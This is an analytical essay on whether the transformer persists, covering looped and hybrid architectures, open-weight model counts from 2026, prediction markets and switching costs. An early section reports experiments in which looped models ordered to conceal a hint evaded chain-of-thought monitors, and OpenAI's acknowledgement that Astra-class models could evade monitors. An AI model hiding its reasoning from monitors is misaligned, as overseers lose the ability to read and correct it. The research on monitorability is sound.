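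Their score allows for questions that the model could have answered without the hint. Suppose the model gets 80 per cent right with the hint and 40 per cent without it. At least half of its correct answers with the hint then depend on it. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 30 per cent of all the correct answers given with the hint, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent.

The cleanest experiment changed only the number of loops in ByteDance's Ouro models. When the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, went from its usual four loops to eight and had orders to conceal the hint, its scores changed as follows:

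| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Five of the tasks showed no consistent decline. Neither lower accuracy nor shorter chains of thought explained the drop on the other three. At eight loops, the models more often treated the hint as a check on their own work or left it out.

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under the same orders, it scored 78.75 per cent on average, and the others ranged from 66.22 to 79.25. These models differ in training data and ability, so the comparison is much weaker than the one within Ouro. Together, the results suggest that a few loops need not hurt monitoring, though adding more can. The models were small, and the logic task had only 50 questions. Nick Kuhn and two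 co-authors, whose forum post Wang and colleagues cite, reported in September 2026 that deep recurrent models were harder to monitor robustly in one setting.

Monitors might be able to read a looped model's activations after each loop. In comments on the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, several people describe informal experiments in which they decoded these activations into words. One commenter found that Ouro-2.6B predicted the same token after every loop more than 95 per cent of the time. A monitor could concentrate on the remaining tokens, but seeing that a prediction changed wouldn't show why the model changed it.

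Probes on the loops need careful controls. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. Probes separated the cases perfectly at every loop, but so did a probe on the input alone. The perfect score was therefore no evidence that the probes were detecting the model's reasoning.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

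The choice between efficiency and readable reasoning became a public dispute in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers criticised the report for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, as saying that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

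Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, the safety report published with the model, in which OpenAI reports finding less incriminating information in Astra's chains of thought. OpenAI also acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors when instructed to. It found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

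Looping may or may not be the cause. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and more capable models generally need to write less. Raschka points out that reusing layers does not suppress the written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model can also do more work before each token. One piece of evidence for looping is an informal test in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, which found that Astra could do about four times as many steps of arithmetic without written reasoning as OpenAI's next best model, and seven times as many as GPT-4. The gap with GPT-4 is surprisingly large for a model at most twice as deep, but better training could explain some of it.

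*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worried that Astra might have an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI had set low, in which case Pachocki's figure would still be correct. A developer under commercial pressure could increase the loops in a finished model, whereas the depth of an ordinary transformer is fixed once training starts. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubted that a limit on depth offers much protection unless the limit is very low.

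### Which consideration has counted for more

OpenAI's restraint with looping is the clearest public example of concern for oversight limiting an architecture. Its researchers say this concern affected how far the company took looping but did not stop it from using the technique. Astra may also keep softmax attention throughout, since looping does not replace it. MiniMax went back to softmax attention but did not give interpretability as a reason.

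The 2025 position paper recommends little more than that developers consider whether to proceed with an architecture that monitors cannot read and, if they release the model, explain the decision in its system card. It also cautions that firm commitments to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out better safety methods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, nevertheless wrote on X that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

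Competition weakens voluntary limits, because a developer keeps the savings from a more efficient design, while a failure of oversight could harm everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry-wide standard. Hidden reasoning also has a commercial advantage, because it makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by training on its outputs.

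The size of the efficiency gain is less certain than the dispute suggests. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. The scaling law discussed earlier points the other way, with a g of less than 1 for looping. If the gain is small, a developer loses little by limiting the loops, and OpenAI's decision doesn't show what it would do if keeping reasoning readable meant giving up a tenfold improvement.

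### Switching costs set by regulation

Rules could raise K, the cost of changing a block, by requiring extra evaluation. Developers already test each important new model, so only the tests that a new block requires beyond the usual ones add to K. Whether rules such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI raise K depends on whether they require such extra tests.

Even at Kimi Linear's g of 1.16, a developer with $1 billion to spend on computation would save about $138 million. An extra $10 million of testing would hardly affect its decision, but a long wait for approval might.

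A cap on opaque serial depth would prohibit designs that exceed it, regardless of test results. Redwood Research proposes only that companies disclose their models' depth, which they can calculate before training. Even disclosure would need an agreed method, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of Gemma 3 1B at no more than 4,490, while Redwood Research's definition gives at most 1,954. A cap could allow hybrids and models with a few loops but exclude designs that reason for thousands of steps without producing any text.

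## What the open-weight models of 2026 are built from

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and usually a configuration file that lists the layers, so anyone can check which blocks they chose. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, collects this information in his LLM Architecture Gallery, a website with one card per model. On 27 November 2026 it had 93 cards dated 2026. All 93 models use softmax attention, and 28 are hybrids.

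### A count by half-year

A model counts as a hybrid in these figures if a recurrent or convolutional mixer replaces attention in at least one layer. Small convolutions inside an attention layer don't count, so Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which has four in every layer, is not a hybrid. DeepSeek's V4 models aren't hybrids either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the term "hybrid attention" for two kinds of softmax attention, both of which first merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens. The table groups this compressed attention with sparse attention. For models that also process images or sound, only the text part counts.

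The last two columns leave out derived models. A model is derived if it starts from another model's weights or closely repeats the size and layer layout of an earlier model in the gallery.

| Token mixers | Jan–June | July–Nov | Jan–June, without derived models | July–Nov, without derived models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 14 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Full attention in some layers, sliding windows in the rest | 14 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
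| Sparse or compressed attention in some or all layers | 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Hybrid | 11 | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| No softmax attention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 48 | 34 | 30 |

Hybrids rose from 24 to 35 per cent of the cards during the year, mostly through new versions of existing hybrids. Without derived models, their share rose only from 26 to 27 per cent. Companies other than the original developer made five of the nine derived hybrids in the second period, using designs from Qwen, Moonshot and NVIDIA. Some models are hard to classify as original or derived. Qwen3.8 27B, for example, has the same layout as Qwen3.6 27B but may have new weights. Depending on how one classifies these models, hybrids make up about 24 to 30 per cent of the year's original designs.

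The decline of full attention is clearer. The share of models that use it in every layer fell from 31 to 10 per cent, or from 24 to 10 per cent excluding derived models. Developers have largely stopped giving every layer access to the whole text, but more of them restrict attention than replace it.

Over a longer period, hybrids have become much more common. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, dated 2 December, summarizes all 138 cards in the gallery. Only three of the 39 cards from before 2026 describe hybrids, compared with four of the six cards that Raschka added after 27 November. One of the other 36 older cards describes xLSTM 7B, the only model in the gallery without any attention.

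The recurrent mixers change quickly. Among the 28 hybrids, eight use Gated DeltaNet, seven use Kimi Delta Attention, seven use a version of Mamba and two use Lightning Attention. The other four, all from Liquid AI, use short convolutions that combine only a few neighbouring tokens. All seven models with Kimi Delta Attention date from July or later. Moonshot had published the mixer and its code in 2025, and three other developers, Upstage, Z.ai and the team behind the Ling models, then built it into their own designs. When one company does the early work and releases it, other developers can use that work to close the tuning gap.

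### What the gallery leaves out

The gallery is one person's selection. Raschka started it with 45 entries, most of them from his earlier articles, as he explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*. He adds models as new reports and configurations appear and corrects errors that readers find, according to *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*. Many models are missing from the gallery, including GLM-5.3, a flagship model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the model in *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), a version of NVIDIA's hybrid Nemotron 3 Super with extra training on Welsh and British material. A writer interested in architecture may also be more likely to include an unusual design than another ordinary one, which would make hybrids look more common than they are.

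Closed models are the larger gap in this evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish which building blocks their flagship models use, so a count of open models would not show whether one of them had dropped softmax attention. In *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures* (2026), Raschka notes that his method works mainly for open-weight models, and that even the technical reports on open models have become less detailed.

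Counting models also gives each one equal weight, regardless of its size or how many people use it. A model with 350 million parameters counts as much as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Size, at least, doesn't seem to distort the result much, because five of the 13 models with a trillion parameters or more are hybrids, close to the share among all models released since July.

### Five designs, layer by layer

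The labels "hybrid" and "attention-only" hide large differences. Five models show the range:

| Model | Parameters, total and used per token | Layers that mix tokens | Share with softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion, 17 billion | 45 Gated DeltaNet, 15 attention | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 attention | 26% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion, 55 billion | 48 Mamba-2, 12 attention | 20% |
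| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion, 8 or 16 billion | 40 attention | 100% |
| GLM-5.4 | about 750 billion, not published | 78 attention, 28 of them run twice | 100% |

Qwen3.5 has the simplest pattern. Raschka describes its 60 layers as 15 repetitions of a four-layer group, with Gated DeltaNet in the first three layers and softmax attention in the fourth. Each layer also has an expert network. Alibaba's Qwen team tried the pattern in a side project, Qwen3-Next, before using it in its main series in February 2026. Only the 15 attention layers keep a KV cache, and together their caches grow by 30 kilobytes per token. If all 60 layers kept caches of the same size, the total would grow by 120 kilobytes per token.

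Kimi K3 follows nearly the same pattern at seven times the size. Moonshot AI put softmax attention in every fourth layer up to layer 92, and also in layer 93, the last, so the model can look up exact tokens just before it makes its prediction. These softmax layers use no position signals. The first layer has an ordinary feed-forward network, and each of the other 92 selects 16 of 896 experts for every token, according to Moonshot AI's model card. To save computation, the experts work on vectors half as long as those passed between layers. Moonshot AI also divided the layers into eight groups of up to 12 and applied Attention Residuals, its replacement for the ordinary residual connection, across these groups.

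NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives a total of 108 layers, but this count is not directly comparable with Kimi K3's. Each Nemotron layer contains either a token mixer (attention or Mamba-2) or an expert network, whereas each Kimi K3 layer contains both. Raschka's card divides the 108 into 48 Mamba-2 layers, 48 expert layers and 12 attention layers. Attention therefore makes up 11 per cent of all the layers but 20 per cent of those that mix tokens.

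By NVIDIA's figures, a recurrent Mamba-2 layer has 256 heads, each with a state of 64 × 128 numbers, or about 2.1 million numbers in all. An attention layer stores 512 numbers per token: two keys and two values of 128 numbers each. The Mamba-2 layer needs more memory than the attention layer for texts shorter than 4,096 tokens. At a million tokens, the attention layer needs about 250 times as much as the Mamba-2 layer.

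In NVIDIA's tests, with 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, Nemotron 3 Ultra generated text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6, both attention-only models. It was only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, another hybrid. Both hybrids were faster than both attention-only models, which fits the expected benefit of recurrent layers, especially since Nemotron uses more parameters per token than any of the other three. But NVIDIA ran Nemotron on different serving software from the rest, so the results don't isolate the effect of the mixer.

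DeepSeek V4.1 Flash achieves similar savings without recurrence. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 20 encoder layers followed by 20 decoder layers. The names recall the 2017 transformer, but here each position in the encoder sees only earlier positions. The decoder layers compute their long-range keys and values from the encoder's final output, so most of a prompt never has to pass through the decoder at all. For a prompt of N tokens, a model with L layers normally performs N × L layer operations. This design needs about

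$$\frac{NL}{2} + \frac{n_{\text{win}}L}{2}$$

where $n_{\text{win}}$ is the number of recent tokens that the decoder must still process for its sliding windows. With 40 layers and a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the total falls from 4 million to just over 2 million. This is also why the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing.

All 40 layers use a sliding window, and all but the first two also attend to selected compressed entries from the whole text. Some of these layers create the entries and select among them. Others reuse an earlier layer's entries but make a new selection, and the rest reuse both the entries and the selection. DeepSeek trained the model with sparse attention from the start. It also added two lookup tables, with 196 billion parameters in total, that store vectors for sequences of two, three or four tokens.

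DeepSeek's long-range cache would grow by about 3 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, compared with 12 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 27 for Kimi K3 and 30 for Qwen3.5. DeepSeek stores it at about 4 bits, which takes 890 bytes per token. An attention-only model can have a smaller cache than a hybrid, which weakens one of the main arguments for recurrent mixers, although Kimi K3 is a much larger model and a hybrid could adopt the same compression.

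GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice. Z.ai announced it on 23 November as its first flagship with this looped design, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). Raschka's card shows each token passing once through layers 1 to 26, twice through layers 27 to 54 and once through the last 24. That makes 106 layer operations with 78 sets of weights, 36 per cent more operations than a single pass. On the second pass, a looped layer attends to the tokens it selected on the first, plus the latest 128. A separate gate for each pass controls how much the layer adds to the running vector.

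GLM-5.2 uses an earlier sparse attention design from DeepSeek. Outside researchers inspected the model's configuration in *LongStraw* (2026) and found that only 21 of its 78 layers select the tokens to attend to, while the other 57 reuse a nearby layer's selection. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on GLM-5 and claims that it matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, though the company admits that the model tends to repeat long stretches of reasoning. Z.ai plans to release the weights after safety work, so outsiders cannot yet check the design, and GLM-5.4 counts only provisionally as an open-weight model.

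Experiments support looping only the middle layers. In *SMELT*, 12-layer models had the lowest loss when about half of their layers ran twice, probably because the first and last layers do specialised work. Four of the 93 models dated 2026 use loops, all from July or later. GLM-5.4 repeats 36 per cent of its layers, a small Inkling model 50 per cent, a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model 56 per cent, and Nanbeige 4.2 all of them.

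### What has hardly changed

Raschka finds it surprising, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, how similar recent models still are to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Meta's Muse Glimmer is a typical attention-only model of 2026. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes 52 identical-looking layers, each with attention followed by a feed-forward network. After every three layers whose attention is limited to a window of 2,048 tokens, there is one whose attention covers the whole text. The feed-forward network widens a vector of 6,656 numbers to 19,968 and narrows it again, just as the original 2017 transformer widened 512 numbers to 2,048. Muse Glimmer's feed-forward network has three matrices instead of the original two, because one produces a gate that scales the output of another.

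These three matrices hold 3 × 6,656 × 19,968 weights, or about 399 million per layer. Over 52 layers that comes to 20.7 billion, or 82 per cent of the weights in the stack. Replacing softmax attention in every layer would leave the design of these matrices unchanged.

Every model in the count has feed-forward layers, and in 71 of the 93, most or all of those layers are expert layers. All the models also generate text one token at a time, and training still centres on predicting the next token. Several developers add a small module that predicts further tokens, mainly to speed up generation. The models' shared reliance on next-token prediction is weak evidence about AI in general, since Raschka set out to collect language models of this kind.

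The residual connection has changed more. At least 13 of the 93 models replace the simple sum x + f(x), two of them in the first half of the year and 11 in the second. Four use Attention Residuals, and nine keep several running vectors for each token instead of one. In DeepSeek's version, four vectors form the rows of a matrix X, and each block updates them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

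Here $A_l$ mixes the four vectors into one input for the block $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the block's output among the four, and $B_l$ mixes the old vectors together. With a single vector and all three set to 1, the formula reduces to x + f(x). Most developers had left this part of the 2017 design alone, but in less than a year it became one of the most actively modified parts, and existing software apparently caused little difficulty.

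### Developers that changed direction

In 2026, Z.ai used recurrent layers in a smaller model but not in its flagship. GLM-5, released in February, used sparse attention in every layer. The larger GLM-5.3 has exactly the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis, so it wasn't a hybrid either, and GLM-5.4, released in November, uses attention throughout. The hybrid was GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, with 34 recurrent layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 11 layers of sparse attention. It is less than half the size of the flagship, and speed and low cost probably matter more for it.

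Moonshot's change was more complete. Its Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, released between January and June, used softmax attention in all 61 layers. K3, released in July, used recurrent mixers in three-quarters of its layers. Moonshot kept those mixers in K3.1 Pro and converted the remaining layers to sparse attention. MiniMax had switched from recurrent mixers to softmax attention in 2025, because it had doubts about the mixers' quality and the software for them was immature.

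Other developers changed mixers but kept their general approach. The Ling models switched from Lightning Attention to Kimi Delta Attention between April and August. Their share of attention layers rose from one in eight to one in six, then returned to one in eight in October. Nanbeige looped its 3-billion-parameter model in July but used 52 separate layers in its 33-billion-parameter model in October. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are all hybrids, but its looped model uses attention throughout.

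These changes are evidence against strong lock-in. If a company can replace most of its mixers between one flagship model and the next, its old kernels and training recipes do not hold it back for long. But the changes were limited, since all the new designs kept some softmax attention and ran on general-purpose chips.

### The four levels of persistence

The counts show clearly whether each reading of the persistence claim holds. The table has an extra row for models that use attention in every mixing layer, because the original four readings do not distinguish them from hybrids.

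| Does this persist? | Jan–June (45 models) | July–Nov (48 models) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact 2017 block | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax attention in every mixing layer | 34 | 31 |
| Softmax attention somewhere in the stack | 45 | 48 |
| An attention-like or recurrent mixer in a residual stack | 45 | 48 |
| A deep network trained by gradient descent | 45 | 48 |

The exact 2017 transformer block has disappeared from new open-weight models, if only because attention has changed. In the 2017 block, each attention head had its own keys and values. Raschka's summary lists only four models that still work this way, all from before 2026. Newer models share keys and values between heads or compress them.

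Every open-weight model of 2026 uses softmax attention somewhere in its stack, which is the reading of lock-in closest to Leventov's. Every model also keeps the residual stack, if that includes designs that carry several running vectors or use learned weights instead of a plain sum. At least 13 models do not keep it if the connection has to be exactly x + f(x).

Hybrids now use attention in only a minority of their mixing layers. The median share is a quarter. The highest is 46 per cent, in Liquid AI's LFM3, and the lowest is one layer in eight, in three of the Ling models. In three other hybrids, K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, even the attention layers are sparse, so no layer attends to the whole of a long text.

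## Forecasts, wagers and expert opinion

The machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether "a Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it will and Rush that it won't.

The proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like" or list the benchmarks that count. A trader on *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market that copies the wager, complained that the wager's website gave no details either. Another trader asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported his answer that such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are. That was an easy case, because expert networks don't change the attention mechanism.

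Hybrids are harder to classify. When someone asked about Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers, a trader replied that a transformer with supporting parts, such as document retrieval, would count if those parts weren't breakthroughs on their own. Neither his answer nor Rush's covers a recurrent mixer that replaces most of the attention.

### Two sites, two probabilities

Manifold's users trade in play money. A Yes share pays out in full if the event happens, so its price serves as a probability. In April 2026 the price for the wager was 64 per cent. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities into one forecast. In October 2025 that forecast was 98 per cent for *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), which has the same deadline as the wager.

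Each site also had an older question with an earlier deadline. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) concerned language modelling in December 2025. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* closed at the start of January 2026.

| Site and deadline | Earlier value | Later value | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
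| Metaculus, January 2027 | 72% (October 2024) | 98% (October 2025) | 19 |
| Manifold, the wager, January 2027 | 56% (August 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | 129 |
| Metaculus, December 2025 | 90% (August 2025) | 94% (November 2025) | 66 |
| Manifold, January 2026 | 68% (December 2024) | 97% (December 2025) | 70 |

In August 2025, the wager stood at 56 per cent on Manifold while Metaculus's version stood at 92 per cent, so the different dates of the two main figures don't explain the gap between them.

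The difference in wording doesn't explain the gap between the two probabilities either. The wager's "Transformer-like" is broader than the Metaculus question's "transformer models", so the wager should have had the higher probability. The Metaculus question, by will_aldred and elifland, probably comes from the same bet, since one of its tags is a misspelt version of Frankle's name.

Uncertainty about the judging could matter more. Suppose a hybrid had an even chance of leading the benchmarks, and almost nobody expected anything more exotic to lead. For the probability to fall from 98 to 64 per cent, traders would have to see a 68 per cent chance that the judges would rule the hybrid not "Transformer-like". That seems too high given Rush's relaxed answer about experts.

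Nineteen people are a small group, but the older Metaculus question had 66 forecasters and was also above 90 per cent. The small group probably accounts for some noise. In late 2025 Metaculus users gave transformers a better chance of leading in January 2027 than they gave transformer-derived models of leading in December 2025, although the second event is more broadly defined and comes sooner. The two questions measure the lead differently, so the forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, but a difference of four points between such forecasts means very little. The spread of opinion on Metaculus was also narrower than the gap between the sites. When 16 people had answered the 2027 question, their combined forecast was 90 per cent, with a range of 80 to 96.5, well above Manifold's price.

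Manifold's price was most likely too low. If the true probability was 98 per cent, anyone who bought at 64 could expect a profit of 53 per cent in under nine months. With real money at stake, traders would keep buying until the price rose enough to remove that profit. But only 25,000 mana, Manifold's play currency, was traded in this market, and the site offers 1,000 to each new user. Traders may also prefer bets that pay out sooner. The older market followed the same pattern. Its price rose from 68 per cent a year before the deadline to 97 in the final month, with no sign in between that a challenger had failed. One such case can't prove a general bias, since events with a 68 per cent chance happen about two times in three.

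Smaller Manifold markets add little evidence. In April 2026, *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 15 per cent, with six traders. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* had ten traders and a 63 per cent probability that the model would be transformer-like. The market's creator alone judges whether it is.

### One hybrid under different rules

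NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 softmax-attention layers, counts as a transformer under the rules of Manifold's older market. That market was to resolve as No only if the best model's architecture differed from a transformer at least as much as a transformer differs from a recurrent network, and the market's creator promised to decide close calls in the transformer's favour. Nemotron keeps some attention, the feed-forward experts and the residual stack, so it differs from a transformer by much less than the rules require.

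Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a stricter rule, under which a hybrid counts as a transformer only if attention does more than half of the mixing between tokens, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. Mamba is explicitly not counted as attention, so Nemotron would qualify only if each of its attention layers had more than four times as many mixing parameters as a Mamba-2 layer, which is very unlikely. The market stood at 51 per cent in February 2026. Of these forecasts, it is the closest to Leventov's conjecture that the transformer block will survive until the first AGI, but its rule would exclude many of the hybrids that he would count as support.

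Kimi K3 is harder to classify under the same rule, which counts "linear attention" as attention but doesn't count recurrence. The model's 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers are both linear attention and recurrent. If they count as attention, all 93 of its mixing layers qualify; otherwise, only 24 do. In unclear cases, the rule uses the developers' description of their model, which may not favour the transformer either. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), for example, presents hybrids as an architecture that has begun to challenge the standard transformer.

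Unlike the older market, Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* can count a hybrid as a new architecture. The hybrid must be a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components, and it must be much better in some important respect and about as good as ordinary transformers at most tasks. In April, the market's probability of such a model by the end of 2026 was 27 per cent.

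| Rule | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| A modified but recognisable transformer counts | Transformer | Transformer |
| Attention must do more than half of the mixing | Not a transformer | Depends on whether Kimi Delta Attention counts |
| A significant fusion counts as new | New, if also much better | New, if also much better |

The last rule also counts diffusion language models, which start from masked or noisy text and refine many positions together. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, is built from transformer blocks, so a model like it could count as a new architecture without containing a new block.

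### Leading models with secret designs

These rules are all hard to apply to the models most likely to lead the benchmarks in January 2027, because their developers keep the designs secret. An earlier market shows how judges tend to handle this. Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* covered several properties of the model that led a difficult mathematics test at the end of 2025. The leader came from OpenAI's GPT series. The market's creator resolved "Transformer-based architecture" as Yes, but "Over 1T parameters" as not applicable. The lack of published information apparently prevented a verdict on the model's size but not on its architecture.

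Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, likewise puts GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 among models with the classic transformer design. He is probably right that they all use attention. But if one of them had recurrent mixers in three-quarters of its layers, outsiders might still call it a transformer. This habit makes a Yes more likely on both sites, and it would make a win for Frankle weak evidence about what the leading models contain.

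### Reasons behind the forecasts

Almost all of these questions are about whether the transformer will last, so a forecaster who expects it to last on merit and one who expects lock-in would both answer Yes. A probability of 98 per cent fits both views, but it indicates that informed people saw no replacement coming within about a year. That is useful because a model that leads in January 2027 would have to be in development well before then. This probability has little bearing on the decades after AGI.

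Some traders gave reasons that have more to do with lock-in than with merit. One bet on the transformer because he doubted that laboratories would pay for a large training run on a new architecture. Another sold his shares against it because he expected research to shift from architecture to better reinforcement learning. If either is right, the transformer could keep its lead even if a better block could be developed.

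### The debate between Kaiser and Jones

In a public debate in spring 2026, Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, defended attention on the grounds that it works and keeps improving with scale. Llion Jones, another co-author, argued that attention may be a local optimum, a design that beats every small variation although a very different one would be better. In his view, its success also keeps people from looking for alternatives.

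The two positions are compatible, because attention can work, scale well and still be a local optimum. The small training gains measured for hybrids fit Jones's account, since designs close to a local optimum should do about equally well, but we would expect similar gains if attention were close to the best possible mixer. Only experiments with very different designs could distinguish these cases, and Jones complains that too few people try them. *The Post-Transformer Era*, by genfutures, quotes a similar complaint from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room". The lack of experiments also contributes to the tuning gap, because a design that nobody tries can't attract money for tuning.

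*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, by Dubach, cites a proof by Alman and Yu that, for some tasks, no mixer can match attention if its computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. The proof relies on a standard assumption in complexity theory. Dubach considers it the best mathematical argument that hybrids, which keep some attention, will come next rather than a clean replacement. It supports Kaiser on merit, but only for such tasks, which may be a small part of what people use language models for.

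The debate was partly a show. Pathway's invitation, *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers*, announced a "tongue-in-cheek" boxing match of ideas between Kaiser and two opponents, Adrian Kosowski of Pathway and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI, with a charity prize for the winning side. Pathway had a commercial interest in the subject because it builds what it calls post-transformer models. Kaiser's interests were mixed, since Sacra's *Pathway* lists him among the company's early backers.

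The labels "transformer" and "post-transformer" are loose. Lechner is on the post-transformer side, but LFM3, a model from Lechner's company Liquid AI, keeps softmax attention in nearly half of its mixing layers and so counts as a transformer under the lenient Manifold rule.

Garcia's *Wall Street Is Financing an AI Engine Its Own Engineers Want* names Jerry Tworek and Rohan Anil, both formerly at frontier laboratories, among the other well-known researchers who want a new architecture. Such opinions are good evidence that experts find the transformer unsatisfactory, but much weaker evidence that a better block exists, since none of these researchers has yet shown one that outperforms the transformer at full scale.

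### Alexander's argument about new paradigms

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes some sceptics' inference that AGI must be far away because the transformer has limits. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a discovery as important as the transformer, or even as important as deep learning, and tries to estimate how long that discovery would take.

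His estimate uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives another sixteen. These are middle estimates, and he puts a 25 per cent chance on waits of only three and five years. His figures fit a simple formula for the chance that the next advance arrives within s years:

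$$P = \frac{s}{t+s}$$

For the transformer, t = 9 and s = 3 give 3/12, or 25 per cent. For deep learning, t = 16 and s = 5 give 5/21, or about 24 per cent. Alexander concludes that even people who think language models are a dead end should allow for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He rejects the objection that discoveries get harder to make, arguing that the number of researchers has also grown and that AI systems may soon join them.

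The same formula gives a rough check on the wager. In April 2026 the transformer was about 8.8 years old and the deadline was 0.7 years away, which implies about a 7 per cent chance of a new paradigm by then. That is closer to Metaculus's estimate than to Manifold's. But the formula uses only age, and it can fail badly. In mid-2016, a year before the transformer paper appeared, it would have given the LSTM, then about 19 years old, a 95 per cent chance of lasting another year without a successor.

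A stronger objection is that the next great discovery may not be the one AGI needs. If only one such discovery in three would be the right one, a 25 per cent chance of a discovery within three years becomes about an 8 per cent chance of the one needed. Alexander's argument still refutes the claim that AGI must be far off because a paradigm is missing, but it gives less support to the particular dates.

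He also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly once it is found. The transformer took five years to reach ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build up computing power, which they now have. Moonshot's experience supports this forecast for a modest change, since Kimi Delta Attention went from publication to the company's flagship model in about nine months. MiniMax's experience is less encouraging because its team spent a year moving between designs that other people already understood, whereas a truly new block would have no kernels or serving software.

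Alexander claims that frontier laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling language models still works. If scaling stalls, he expects them to try the alternatives they already have and to find one that works within a few months.

Developers have been less cautious than he suggests. Moonshot, Alibaba and NVIDIA all moved most of their mixers to recurrence while larger models were still getting better. *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, a June 2026 issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, to work on new architectures. Dubach also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting on a new architecture that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Under the switching rule, such a bet makes sense even while scaling works.

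## Arguments about the period after the first AGI

An AGI by Leventov's definition could do most economically valuable work better than people, presumably including designing, programming and testing AI models. People have led every major change in neural-network building blocks so far, so those changes are only indirect evidence about what would happen after the first AGI. AI that could do this work would make it easier to find better blocks and switch to them, but it could also improve the existing ones.

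### Switching costs with AI labour

The switching rule compares the saving on future computation, C, with the switching cost, K. Rearranged, it gives the smallest efficiency advantage that justifies a switch:

$$g > \frac{1}{1 - K/C}, \qquad K = \frac{E}{a} + X$$

E is today's cost of the engineering work, such as writing kernels and serving software, and a is the factor by which AI divides that cost. X is the cost of computation for trial runs. The amounts below are illustrative, with a = 10 in the last two rows.

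| Situation | Engineering | Trial runs | Future computation | Smallest g worth a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | 1.11 |
| AI labour, trials cost the same | $0.05 billion | $0.5 billion | $100 billion | 1.006 |
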